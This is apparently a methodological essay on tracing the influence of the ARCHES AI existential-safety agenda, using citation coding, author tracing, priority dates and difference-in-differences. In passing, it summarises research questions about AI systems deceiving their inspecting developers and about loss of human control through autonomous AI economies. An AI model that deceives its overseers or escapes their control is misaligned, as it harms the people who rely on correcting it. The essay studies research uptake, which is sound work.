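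This citation is coded as "other framing" because the paper cites ARCHES for a risk without mentioning the taxonomy or a direction. The paper comes close to some of the multi/multi material. For example, it calls for research on how people relate to larger multi-agent systems, and for AI delegates that could represent people's interests. But the citing passage doesn't connect any of this to a direction, so the paper fails the first requirement for uptake.

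Krueger is one of the paper's six authors, so this is also a self-citation. It shows that he still found an idea from ARCHES useful. The other five may have learned the idea from him in conversation rather than from the published report.

| Work | Year | Use of ARCHES | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Says which kinds of delegation the report covers | Delegation taxonomy |
| Burden | 2024 | One of six works cited for interest in AI risk | General mention of existential risk |
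| Delaney and colleagues | 2024 | One of seven main sources for research categories; page reference on formal proofs | Item in a list of agendas; specific direction (mention only) |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 2025 | Warning about many interacting AI systems | Other framing (self-citation) |

If a paper with two codes counts as half in each, the totals are *G* = 1, *F* = 2, *O* = ½, *M* = ½ and *U* = 0.

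### Are directions rarely cited?

None of these four papers uses ARCHES's concept of prepotence, and only one uses its taxonomy, the same number that cite a specific direction. People who know ARCHES sometimes suppose that it is cited mostly for the concept or the taxonomy and rarely for a direction, but these papers don't support the first half of that claim. Framing is the most common use only if we also count the warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and then half of the framing comes from a self-citation.

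At least one essay outside the academic indexes does use the concept of prepotence. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* would get the prepotence code, and also the code for other framing because it separates existential safety from safety in general. Adding it would make framing look more common, but an essay about terminology was bound to draw on the framing of ARCHES.

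The second half of the claim may well be true, but the sample is too small to show it. Suppose that ARCHES has 44 citing papers, the unverified figure from the aggregator page, and that 22 of them take up a direction. The chance that four papers picked at random would include none of those 22 is

(22 × 21 × 20 × 19) / (44 × 43 × 42 × 41) ≈ 0.054

Even if half of the citing papers were cases of uptake, a random sample of four would include none of them about 5% of the time.

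These four works are also not a random sample. They were already known to cite ARCHES, and they are two broad arguments about AI risk, an essay on evaluation methods and a literature review. None reports an experiment on a topic such as machine communication or corrigibility, where uptake is most likely to appear. The table contains only one person's codes, so kappa can't be calculated. The longer works may also cite ARCHES in other passages.

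It would be better to code all of the citing papers. Two people could code a few dozen within days. They should then go through the reference lists of technical papers on the directions' topics, starting with narrow ones such as Direction 14 or Direction 22. An author who works on modelling committees and cites ARCHES probably has a particular reason to cite it.

### The 80 company papers

Delaney and colleagues looked for research on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each paper into one of eleven categories. Their results might seem to offer another kind of evidence.

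| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Twelve of the 29 ARCHES directions involve several AI systems, so the zero for multi-agent safety looks like a bad result for them. It does not necessarily mean that the companies read the agenda, or could have, and did nothing about those twelve directions.

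The zero is partly due to the method. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the single category that fitted best, so a paper mainly about robustness that also dealt with several interacting systems would count only as robustness. They also searched for particular terms in titles, and required the first author to work at one of the companies unless the paper was on a company's website. They acknowledge that this left out relevant work, including Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for how AI agents behave towards one another. DeepMind also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although it doesn't describe its work in terms of safety.

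Still, the companies seem to have published much less on multi-agent safety than on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues suggest much the same reason as Critch did on the podcast, which is that it may be unclear whom to blame when several systems cause a failure together. They don't cite ARCHES or Critch for this. They may have picked up the argument from one of them or thought of it themselves, since it isn't a difficult idea.

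ARCHES was one of their seven main sources, and a large part of it is about multiple systems, but they didn't cite it in their section on multi-agent safety, where it would have been most relevant. They credited other agendas there, including one on cooperative AI from 2020 and a survey from 2024. That omission is better evidence of how ARCHES was received than the zero, which reflects what three companies published and would have been the same if nobody had written ARCHES. A large number would have been equally ambiguous. The 31 papers on human feedback overlap with Direction 6, but their main technique dates from 2017, three years before ARCHES.

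### Did the newsletter steer readers towards the framing?

If a full count showed that authors cite the framing more often than the directions, one possible reason would be that many of them never saw the directions. The Alignment Newsletter highlighted ARCHES soon after it appeared, but its summary left out the directions, partly to save space. Someone who relied on that summary could cite the taxonomy but none of the directions.

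A later issue, on Critch's podcast interview, had a similar emphasis. It was mostly about whether to work on single-single or multi-multi problems. The newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, compared the two on importance, neglect and tractability, and ended up fairly uncertain which he would recommend to someone with technical skills. A reader would have come away thinking of ARCHES as one side of an argument about priorities.

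Carlsmith's footnote fits this explanation well. The newsletter issue about the podcast also summarised his earlier report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, so he had a good reason to look at it. In several footnotes of the report on power-seeking, he thanks Shah for comments and discussion. He writes "single-single" and "multi-multi" with hyphens, as the newsletter does, while ARCHES uses slashes. Both the footnote and the newsletter's discussion present the taxonomy and then a disagreement with Critch about priorities.

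None of this proves that Carlsmith relied on the newsletter. Many people write these terms with hyphens, and he also uses the term "multi-single", which isn't in that issue's account of the podcast. He must therefore have had at least one other source, which could easily have been ARCHES itself.

The explanation fits the other papers less well. Krueger would have known the directions without a newsletter, so it can't account for *Gradual Disempowerment*. Burden could have cited ARCHES without knowing either the framing or the directions. Delaney and colleagues gave page numbers, which suggests that they used the full report, and theirs is the only paper of the four to cite a direction. We would expect this if reading the full report makes people more likely to cite directions, but it is a single case.

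The October 2020 essay is better evidence against the newsletter explanation. Its writer, who came to ARCHES through the podcast, knew about the directions and still used only the framing. But the podcast could have had the same effect as the newsletter, because the Future of Life Institute presented the episode as about terminology, prepotent AI and the harm competing systems might do to everyone else. CHAI's announcement, though, put the 29 directions first and prepotence second, so not all of the publicity put the framing first.

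A more ordinary explanation may be enough. Authors tend to cite works on existential risk in introductions and reviews of related work, where a concept or category is useful and a detailed research proposal usually isn't. If this explanation is right, they would have favoured the framing even if every summary had listed all 29 directions.

A scorer could test the newsletter explanation by separating the citing papers that quote ARCHES or give page numbers, which shows that their authors opened it, from those that do neither. If the newsletter was responsible, directions should be much more common in the first group. The scorer should compare papers of the same kind, because technical papers are more likely both to give page numbers and to have a use for a direction.

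## How to trace a direction through authors and later texts

One way to look for uptake that citation counts miss is to follow the work of ARCHES's authors, the people who helped them, and their later collaborators. Tracing authors also helps with papers that do cite ARCHES, because it shows what those authors were doing before 2020.

### The procedure

The list of people starts with Critch and Krueger, and their acknowledgements add 27 names. Critch thanks 18 people for conversations of at least three uninterrupted hours about existential risk from AI. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the researchers Michael Dennis and Patrick LaVictoire. Eight others, including Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, gave editorial feedback, and one more person helped with the bibliography's hyperlinks.

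The editors must have read at least part of a draft. The people who talked with Critch may have shaped ARCHES without reading it, so if their later work resembles one of its directions, the idea may have been theirs first.

The scorer then adds the later co-authors and students of Critch and Krueger, and collects what everyone on the list has published since May 2020. That date is only a rough cutoff. The ARCHES bibliography includes web pages that Critch and Krueger consulted in December 2017 and May 2018, so their colleagues had more than two years to pick up ideas before the report came out. On the other hand, a paper from autumn 2020 may have been mostly finished before ARCHES was available. The scorer also needs each person's earlier publications, for comparison.

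Next, the scorer matches the papers to directions, using the coders' sheet of 29 titles and descriptions. Most papers will match none. For those that do match, the scorer compares the texts closely and looks for anything that carried over. Shared terms are the easiest to spot but usually the weakest evidence, since people pick them up from many places. An unusual argument is stronger evidence, and so is an invented example, because two people seldom invent the same one. Authors may also thank Critch or Krueger for suggesting a problem. Grant proposals are especially useful because applicants write them before doing the work and must explain why they chose it, though they also tailor the explanation to the funder.

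Each link between ARCHES and a later work then gets a grade.

| Grade | Evidence required | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | Someone involved wrote at the time that ARCHES started or changed the work | A grant proposal quotes Direction 14 as the source of its question |
| **Probable** | The later work shares something unusual with ARCHES, its authors had access to the report, and no other source explains the similarity as well | A former student of Krueger's tests the penalty for unreadable messages suggested under Direction 14, without citing it |
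| **Only compatible** | The topic, people or common terms match, but they could easily have matched without ARCHES | A colleague of Critch's publishes on communication between robots |

If a student got an idea from one of Critch's papers, the scorer still has to check whether ARCHES influenced that paper. The case for ARCHES's influence on the student is only as strong as the weaker of these two links.

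### Direction 12 and open-source game theory

Direction 12, generative models of open-source equilibria, is about decision-makers that can see some or all of each other's inner workings, as when one program reads another's source code. Classical game theory assumes that players can think in private. Critch and Krueger wanted to know what happens between people and an AI system when that assumption fails. They asked whether the system could learn to deceive its developers even though they can inspect it, and whether its mere existence could intimidate or corrupt them into using it in ways that harm the public. They suggested starting with one person and one fairly transparent system.

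Two years later, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) proved several theorems in open-source game theory and posed ten open problems. Critch had thanked Dennis and Russell in ARCHES. Judged only by its people and topic, the paper looks like an excellent case of uptake.

The paper is about programs that choose whether to cooperate or defect in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One program is called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than *k* characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If *k* is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate.

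The explanation comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Let □*p* mean that the statement *p* has a proof. The theorem is that if we can prove □*p* → *p*, we can prove *p* itself. Here *p* is "both copies cooperate". If *p* has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true, so □*p* → *p* holds. By Löb's theorem, *p* then has a proof, which the copies find, so they cooperate. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so the paper relies on a version for proofs of bounded length that Critch published in 2019. By similar reasoning, a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy.

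Direction 12 and the paper both cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on programs that read each other's code, work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass on players who can partly see through one another, and Critch's 2019 article. But anyone writing about this small field would probably cite some of these. Suppose 90% of papers inspired by Direction 12 would cite Tennenholtz, and 80% of other papers on the subject would too. The citation is then only about 1.1 times (0.90 / 0.80) as likely if the direction inspired the paper as if it didn't, so it is very weak evidence of influence.

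An example borrowed from Direction 12 would be far better evidence that the direction inspired a paper. In one of its examples, two nations have spies who leak each other's plans for a trade embargo. If 10% of inspired papers and only 0.1% of other papers used that example, an inspired paper would be 100 times as likely to contain it. Critch and colleagues open with a different example, in which companies read each other's bylaws.

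The aims also differ. The theorems are about programs dealing with programs, not about a person trying to oversee an AI system. Direction 12 includes a warning against developing ways for AI systems to coordinate with each other before there are ways for them to coordinate with people, since this might shut people out of productive work. Critch and colleagues hope that human institutions could use some of their results, but their paper is closer to the research covered by that warning than to the experiment with one person and one system.

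None of the paper's 75 references is to ARCHES. The paper does cite two other research agendas that Dafoe wrote or co-wrote, so its authors had no general objection to citing agendas. One of the two is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which the paper credits with a call to study the risks and benefits of AI systems that cooperate. The omission is only weak evidence against uptake, because Critch may have thought a report on human extinction would put off economists, or may not have thought to cite it.

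Critch's earlier publications are more informative. His 2019 article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* already had "open-source game theory" in its title. Its permanent identifier contains the year 2017, which suggests that the journal had it well before ARCHES came out. In 2014, LaVictoire and five others published two papers on using Löb's theorem to get programs to cooperate, and Critch thanks three of the six in ARCHES. The simplest history is that the 2014 papers led to Critch's 2019 article, which led separately to Direction 12 and to the 2022 paper.

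The link from the 2019 article to the 2022 paper is therefore documented, while the link from Direction 12 is only compatible. The Direction 12 link might deserve a better grade, because writing ARCHES could have persuaded Critch to return to the subject or given Dennis and Russell a reason to join him. A dated draft, a grant proposal or their own testimony could show this. A footnote in the 2022 paper mentions several earlier reviewers of the draft, so work began some time before August 2022, and the start date is worth finding out.

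*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium (2022)* cites this paper. A chain that runs through the 2022 paper can't get a better grade than "only compatible", however clearly the later authors used it, so the citation isn't enough to credit Direction 12 with a second generation of research.

### TASRA and citations to a successor

A year after the game theory paper, Critch and Russell (2023) published *TASRA* ("Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), which sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them. Its six types range from harms for which no one in particular is responsible, through products that turn out bigger or worse than their makers expected, to AI weapons used by states.

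In TASRA, Critch and Russell distinguish single/single, multi/single and multi/multi delegation when they discuss AI that turns out worse than expected. The terms have much the same meanings as in ARCHES, and are also written with slashes, though single/multi is missing. TASRA's story "The Production Web" also closely resembles the economy of autonomous corporations in ARCHES, and seems to have been carried over from it. In the story, automated companies supply one another with materials, buildings, transport and robots until they no longer depend on people. They end up using so much farmland, water and oxygen that humanity may not survive.

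Critch and Russell's reference list does not include ARCHES. For the problem of one system serving several people, they cite three papers that Critch wrote or co-wrote in 2017 and 2018, two of them with Russell.

Those papers could explain an interest in multi/single problems, but the terms and the story together make it probable that this part of TASRA comes from ARCHES. This is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because Critch wrote both and might have kept using his own concepts even if he had never published the 2020 report. Russell had spent hours discussing AI risk with him and could have learned the terms that way.

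TASRA also touches on capacity oversight criteria, the topic of Direction 26. Critch and Russell suggest that heavy use of computing resources could trigger oversight. They cite Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who had told a US Senate committee that companies should have to report large training runs, models and computing clusters, such as those with more than 1,000 AI chips. Critch knew Direction 26, but the thresholds come from Matheny. Passing on his proposal is also not research on the direction, so this would fail the test for uptake.

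Later authors have cited TASRA in places where they might have cited ARCHES. The most prominent examples are the International AI Safety Reports, which summarise the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Both Bengio (2025) and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include TASRA among their sources on loss of control. ARCHES does not appear among the nearly 200 references around that entry in either report, but a scorer should search the complete lists before concluding that neither cites it. The same part of the 2025 list includes papers on related subjects co-written by Critch and by Krueger, so unfamiliarity with the two researchers probably doesn't explain the omission.

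A later report can draw citations away from an earlier one without anyone intending it. People who want a source for a claim about AI risk will often choose the more recent and shorter one, and TASRA is much shorter than ARCHES. TASRA also has a better-known co-author, who was a senior adviser to both International AI Safety Reports, though that doesn't show he suggested citing it. Readers who check TASRA's references for older work won't find ARCHES there, and some will copy the citation to TASRA into their own papers. After this happens a few times, ARCHES could still be affecting how people think even though its citation count has stopped rising.

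Other recent papers have cited TASRA. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* lists it with several other classifications of risk. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, which is about ways everyone might die, discusses it as earlier work but notes that it does not explicitly consider that outcome. ARCHES is about human extinction throughout, so it would have been the closer precedent. The reference lists of such papers need checking for both titles, because ARCHES loses no citation to its successor when a paper cites both.

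A citation of TASRA should count as indirect framing influence from ARCHES only if the citing passage uses something that TASRA took from ARCHES, such as the types of delegation. If 60 papers cited TASRA but not ARCHES, and three of them used those types, the scorer would have three candidates. The 2025 safety report wouldn't be a candidate, because it cites TASRA for the claim that losing control of AI could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction, which many other sources could have supported.

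### What tracing gets wrong

Author tracing tends to credit ARCHES for interests that people already had. Both ARCHES authors had already helped write agendas that overlap with it. Krueger co-wrote *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), a proposal to learn what people want from their feedback, which ARCHES describes as corresponding closely to Direction 6. Critch co-wrote a 2016 agenda with similar overlaps. If either of them published on preference learning in 2021, he may have been continuing his earlier work.

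To reduce this error, the scorer should write down what each person was working on before ARCHES and give credit only for a change. An author who had always studied how programs cooperate, and then added a human player after 2020, would be a better candidate for credit than one who proved another theorem about programs. Even a change may have another cause, such as growth in the whole field. *Gradual Disempowerment* at least cites ARCHES, but Krueger co-wrote it, so the same problem arises.

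Well-known people are also much easier to trace. They have complete publication lists, give interviews and appear in other people's acknowledgements, while a master's student may leave behind one unpublished thesis. Suppose five well-known researchers and 20 obscure ones took up a direction, and the scorer finds 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The scorer would find four well-known researchers and two obscure ones, and miss the other 19. Well-known people would appear to account for two-thirds of the uptake, when their true share was a fifth.

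Starting from the acknowledgements makes this worse, because most of the people Critch knew well enough to talk to for three hours were already part of a small community. The scorer should also take a random sample of papers on the direction's topic and trace their authors with equal effort. This would include some people with no connection to Critch or Krueger and show how often a connection occurs by chance, which will be often in a small field. Matheny, for instance, is a source for TASRA, and ARCHES quotes his 2007 paper on extinction.

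Shared vocabulary can mislead similarly. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe how people delegate tasks to AI systems and ask whose goals the systems should serve. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In their example of a social alignment failure, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator wants, but harms others by making politics more polarised.

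Much of this would fit in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger also prefer to talk about delegation there, allow an institution to delegate, and worry about a system that satisfies its owner but harms others. Korinek and Balwit even give avoiding human extinction as an example of a goal nearly everyone shares, much as Critch and Krueger do. There is also a personal connection, since both pairs thank Dafoe for his comments.

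Korinek and Balwit say they took their terms from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act in its interest. For example, an employer wants a worker to make an effort but can't always see whether they do. Korinek and Balwit cite a classic 1976 article on the subject by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, but they don't cite ARCHES. Korinek is an economist, so he would not have needed ARCHES to learn about delegation.

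The link is only compatible with influence from ARCHES. Dafoe could have mentioned ARCHES to Korinek and Balwit, but that possibility isn't evidence that it influenced them. "Delegation" is too common a word to show much by itself. "Multi/multi delegation" would have been much better evidence, because economists don't normally use that term. Korinek and Balwit mainly distinguish between the operator and society, whereas the ARCHES taxonomy also depends on how many AI systems there are.

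## How to test whether a direction would have grown anyway

Korinek and Balwit seem to have reached the idea of delegation through economics, without help from ARCHES. Researchers in other fields may also have reached some of the 29 directions independently. To credit ARCHES with a direction's growth, a scorer needs a rough estimate of how much the direction would have grown without the report.

### Two reasons for missing citations

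Multiple discovery happens when several people find the same thing without access to one another's work. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people made them again. Robert Merton concluded from such cases that individual genius can't explain discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog essay on his work, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. Merton (1963) added that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out multiples, so the theory was itself a multiple discovery.

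A large test supports Merton's main claim but not his statistical model. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as a multiple. Merton had assumed that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if discoveries occurred at random at one average rate. With an average of one discoverer each, only about one discovery in 1,700 would have six or more. Li, Lin and Wu found a long tail of much larger groups, and saw the same pattern in three other collections, including Merton's own 264 cases.

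Some research topics probably attract dozens of teams that know nothing of each other, while others attract nobody. If so, a scorer can't estimate one rate of independent convergence and apply it to all 29 directions.

Citation data can't show that two discoveries were independent, though. In one of the study's examples, two papers from 1953 replaced an incorrect triple-helix model of DNA with the double helix. James Watson and Francis Crick wrote one, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling wrote the other. Li, Lin and Wu describe Franklin and Gosling's proposal as independent, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data before they published. Private contact like this is also a problem when scoring ARCHES.

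ARCHES could also be missing from reference lists because its ideas became so familiar that people stopped citing their source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. For example, physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers use an idea without citing its source. They used software to find phrases that nearly always refer to the same few papers, such as "quantum discord", and counted the papers that use a phrase without citing any of its sources. They found 343 such topics in physics. They provisionally estimate that the founding papers had about as many of these hidden citations as ordinary ones, and that the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many.

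ARCHES probably isn't famous enough to attract hidden citations. The founding papers averaged 434 ordinary citations, roughly ten times the unverified total of 44 for ARCHES, although some less cited papers had hidden citations too. A hidden citation also depends on a phrase that belongs to one source. "Prepotent AI" would qualify, but "preference learning" and "corrigibility" are older than ARCHES. A search for hidden citations could therefore find some work that used the ARCHES framing, but it would miss nearly all the work that took up its directions.

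Meng and colleagues also found that, for most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work which cited the founding paper. For one topic in theoretical physics, the work most often cited instead was a review by the founding papers' own authors. Papers could similarly be citing TASRA instead of ARCHES, but a search for these indirect citations would miss them because TASRA doesn't cite ARCHES.

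Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Multiple discovery | Obliteration by incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | Often before the team could have seen ARCHES | After ARCHES had become known |
| Early papers on the topic | Few or none cite ARCHES | Many cite ARCHES, but the share falls later |
| Works that later papers cite instead | Mostly unconnected with ARCHES | Often based on ARCHES |
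| Terms | Already common in the field | Distinctive to ARCHES, with no source given |

A falling share of citations does not by itself show obliteration. Suppose 8 of 10 papers on a topic cite ARCHES in 2021, and 10 of 100 do in 2025. The other 90 papers may have taken the idea from the early papers, or their authors may have come from another field and never encountered it. If most of the 90 cite the early papers, obliteration is more likely. Some authors will have read ARCHES and used a little-known idea from it without citing it, which is neither multiple discovery nor obliteration.

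### The state of work before ARCHES

The simplest test is to check how much work on a direction existed before 2020. ARCHES is a convenient place to start because its entries for the directions include "Actionability" passages, which name earlier research that a newcomer could build on.

Direction 1, transparency and explainability, is research on ways to inspect the inner workings of an AI system and explain its decisions. Critch and Krueger begin its Actionability passage by acknowledging that such research is already active, citing 14 works. Yosinski and colleagues (2015) and Olah and colleagues (2017) made tools for visualizing what happens inside a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) explained individual decisions by finding the few input features that affected them most. Hendricks and colleagues (2016) produced explanations in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues (2018)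 worked on making systems easier for people to inspect, and van Lent and colleagues studied explainable AI as early as 2004.

Three more works are about robots. Dragan and colleagues (2013) and Fisac and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to make a robot's movements and plans easier to anticipate, and Nikolaidis and colleagues (2016) studied how people and robots adapt to each other. The remaining five are about communication, dialogue systems and the psychology of explanation. One of them, Lombrozo (2007), found that people prefer simple explanations.

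Because so much work was already under way, the growth of explainability after 2020 is hardly evidence of ARCHES's influence. Delaney and colleagues counted 19 company papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Those papers follow more obviously from the work of Chris Olah, who later led interpretability research at Anthropic, than from ARCHES.

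A scorer should look for what the passage specifically asks for. The system built by Hendricks and colleagues gave explanations after the fact, which did not always match how it had reached its decisions. Critch and Krueger wanted explanations that were faithful to the system's actual reasoning. They warned that training a system only to convince people in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it is wrong. But a later paper on faithful explanations could easily have drawn on Hendricks and colleagues instead, since they had themselves suggested looking deeper into the network.

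A much odder suggestion in the same passage would be a better marker. People would occasionally rate how understandable a system's explanations were, and a program designed to follow human conversations would provide more frequent scores, since people could rate only a few explanations. A 2021 paper that combined these two sources of feedback would be a good candidate for uptake.

Other directions started with very different amounts of earlier work. Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, is about AI systems that are right 90% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. Critch and Krueger cite seven papers from 2017 and 2018 on improving calibration, so this direction was already growing quickly. For Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, they name no earlier work on what it would take to build prepotent AI. They propose starting by measuring how computing resources translate into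 winning games. Growth from almost nothing would be better evidence of ARCHES's influence, although other people can still start such work independently, as Matheny did with thresholds for reporting large training runs.

ARCHES probably had the most room to make a difference on AI systems shared by several people or institutions. Critch and Krueger say that four of the five earlier agendas they reviewed did not directly address systems with multiple stakeholders. In their view, the fifth, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), touches on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

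The Actionability passages list works the two authors chose to help people get started, and don't survey the whole field. A short list may mean only that they didn't know a field well, so a scorer should search the literature up to May 2020 separately. Even a crowded field doesn't rule out uptake, because ARCHES may have changed what one person in it chose to do.

### Priority dates and Cooperative AI

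When a project resembles ARCHES, its dates may show whether ARCHES could have inspired it. The most interesting case is Cooperative AI, a research programme on how people and AI systems can find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme's agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It divides the subject into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions.

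Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its user wants from the "horizontal" problem of coordinating several parties whose preferences all count. This is close to the contrast in ARCHES between single/single and multi/multi delegation. Both texts came out in 2020 and Dafoe had given feedback on ARCHES, but that doesn't show that one led to the other.

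| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Critch and Krueger consult a web page that they later cite in ARCHES |
| August 2019 | Dafoe and colleagues write their first draft |
| 30 May 2020 | Critch and Krueger submit ARCHES to arXiv, and CHAI announces it |
| 4 June 2020 | The workshop statement begins to circulate among potential co-organisers |
| Around 10 June 2020 | ARCHES becomes public on arXiv (estimate) |
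| 1 September 2020 | The workshop statement appears online |
| 15 December 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues finish the current draft |

The 10 June estimate comes from the paper's identifier. According to the help page *Availability of submissions*, arXiv numbers a paper in the month it is announced. ARCHES has a June number, about 5,000th in the sequence, which fits the date of 11 June on its title page. Some files print the day on which arXiv processed them, according to another help page, *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*

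People who relied on arXiv therefore probably couldn't have read ARCHES before the workshop statement began to circulate. The notice from CHAI suggests that a copy was available elsewhere by 30 May, but that would still have left only five days. The draft from August 2019 is much better evidence, because it shows that Dafoe and his co-authors were at work some nine months before ARCHES came out. The published report can't have started their project.

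A draft of ARCHES or a conversation with Critch could still have influenced Dafoe and his co-authors, since work on ARCHES had begun by 2017. They thank Critch for input and discussion, and their acknowledgements and those in ARCHES both include Nick Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans, Toby Ord and Rohin Shah. In a group this small, Dafoe may also have influenced ARCHES.

Dafoe and colleagues cite ARCHES in a footnote as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation, alongside two other recent statements with similar aims. Under the codebook, this counts as an item in a list of agendas rather than uptake. They treat ARCHES as a parallel effort, as we would expect if they had reached the subject independently.

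In 1997, Sarit Kraus argued for studying AI agents whose interests partly conflict, and organised the subject by the number and kind of agents, among other things. Dafoe and colleagues say that these distinctions recur in their paper. They also had evidence of a gap in their field. In machine learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, as in chess and poker, compared with only 2% in economics.

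Cooperative AI therefore most likely developed independently of ARCHES and converged on similar ideas. The August 2019 draft and the date of Dafoe's feedback on ARCHES would help test this. If the draft already distinguishes vertical from horizontal coordination, and Dafoe had not yet seen ARCHES or discussed its ideas with Critch, he and his co-authors didn't get the distinction from ARCHES. If the distinction appears only in later drafts, ARCHES may have contributed it. Until someone checks, the link is consistent with influence but doesn't establish it.

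For other projects too, a scorer needs to know when the team began and when its members could first have seen ARCHES or heard its ideas. Publication dates are poor evidence of either.

### Growth compared with similar topics

A third test uses difference-in-differences, a method that economists often use to estimate the effect of a new law or policy. The scorer compares the growth of ARCHES directions with the growth of similar topics that ARCHES left out. Let *D* be the yearly number of papers on the directions and *S* the yearly number on the similar topics, with 0 for the period before ARCHES and 1 for the period after:

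Estimated effect = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

The second bracket is an estimate of how much the directions would have grown anyway. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Papers per year (invented) | 2017–2019 | 2021–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHES directions | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Similar topics not in ARCHES | 10 | 30 | +20 |

The estimated effect is 60 − 20 = 40 extra papers a year. But the similar topics tripled, while the directions grew only two and a half times. If the directions had also tripled, they would have reached 120 papers a year, which is 20 more than they did. The same data can therefore make ARCHES look helpful or harmful, depending on whether we expect topics to grow by equal numbers or equal proportions. Equal proportions are usually the more sensible assumption for topics of such different sizes.

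Both versions assume that the two groups would have grown in the same way without ARCHES. A scorer can check whether they grew in the same way before 2020, and can repeat the calculation as if ARCHES had come out in 2017. If that false date produces an equally large "effect", the effect found with the real date is weak evidence that ARCHES made a difference.

The method works best when a policy starts at different times in different places, because some other change is then unlikely to coincide with every start date. All 29 directions became public together, so despite their number, anything else that changed in mid-2020 could be responsible for their growth. One large change came in the same week that ARCHES was submitted, when OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

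Good comparison topics are also hard to find. Safe exploration, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error, is a possible choice because it isn't among the directions. But a paper on it may contribute to Direction 11, deference to humans, if the system learns when to ask for help. Researchers can also move between topics. If ARCHES persuaded people to write ten papers on corrigibility that would otherwise have been about safe exploration, *D* would rise by ten and *S* would fall by ten, so the estimated effect would be 20 papers.

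Other agendas promoted many of the same problems. Critch and Krueger connect Direction 3, formal verification, with the "Verification" heading in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* began encouraging work on several of the multi-agent topics at the end of 2020. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* promoted safe exploration, one of the comparison topics. The calculation would measure the combined effect of these agendas, and there is no obvious way to isolate the effect of ARCHES.

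The surge of interest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 makes the comparison even harder, because it didn't affect every topic equally. Research on learning from human feedback had an immediate use in chatbots, so it stood to gain much more than research on safe exploration for robots. Ending the comparison in late 2022 would avoid this problem, but would leave people only two and a half years to read ARCHES, start a project and publish the results.

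Even with perfect comparison topics, the effect might be too small to detect. If ARCHES led to five extra papers on explainability, they would be hard to notice among the thousands that researchers would have written anyway. Five extra papers on modelling committees would stand out more, but a single workshop could also produce that many.

### What data exist

Published mappings of AI safety research could supply some of the counts, though none was designed for this purpose. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers, keeping 383 of the almost 2,800 papers they screened. They found that yearly publications had been growing since 2016, four years before ARCHES, and attribute this growth partly to the spread of deep learning. Anyone who simply compared totals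 before and after 2020 would credit ARCHES with some of that growth.

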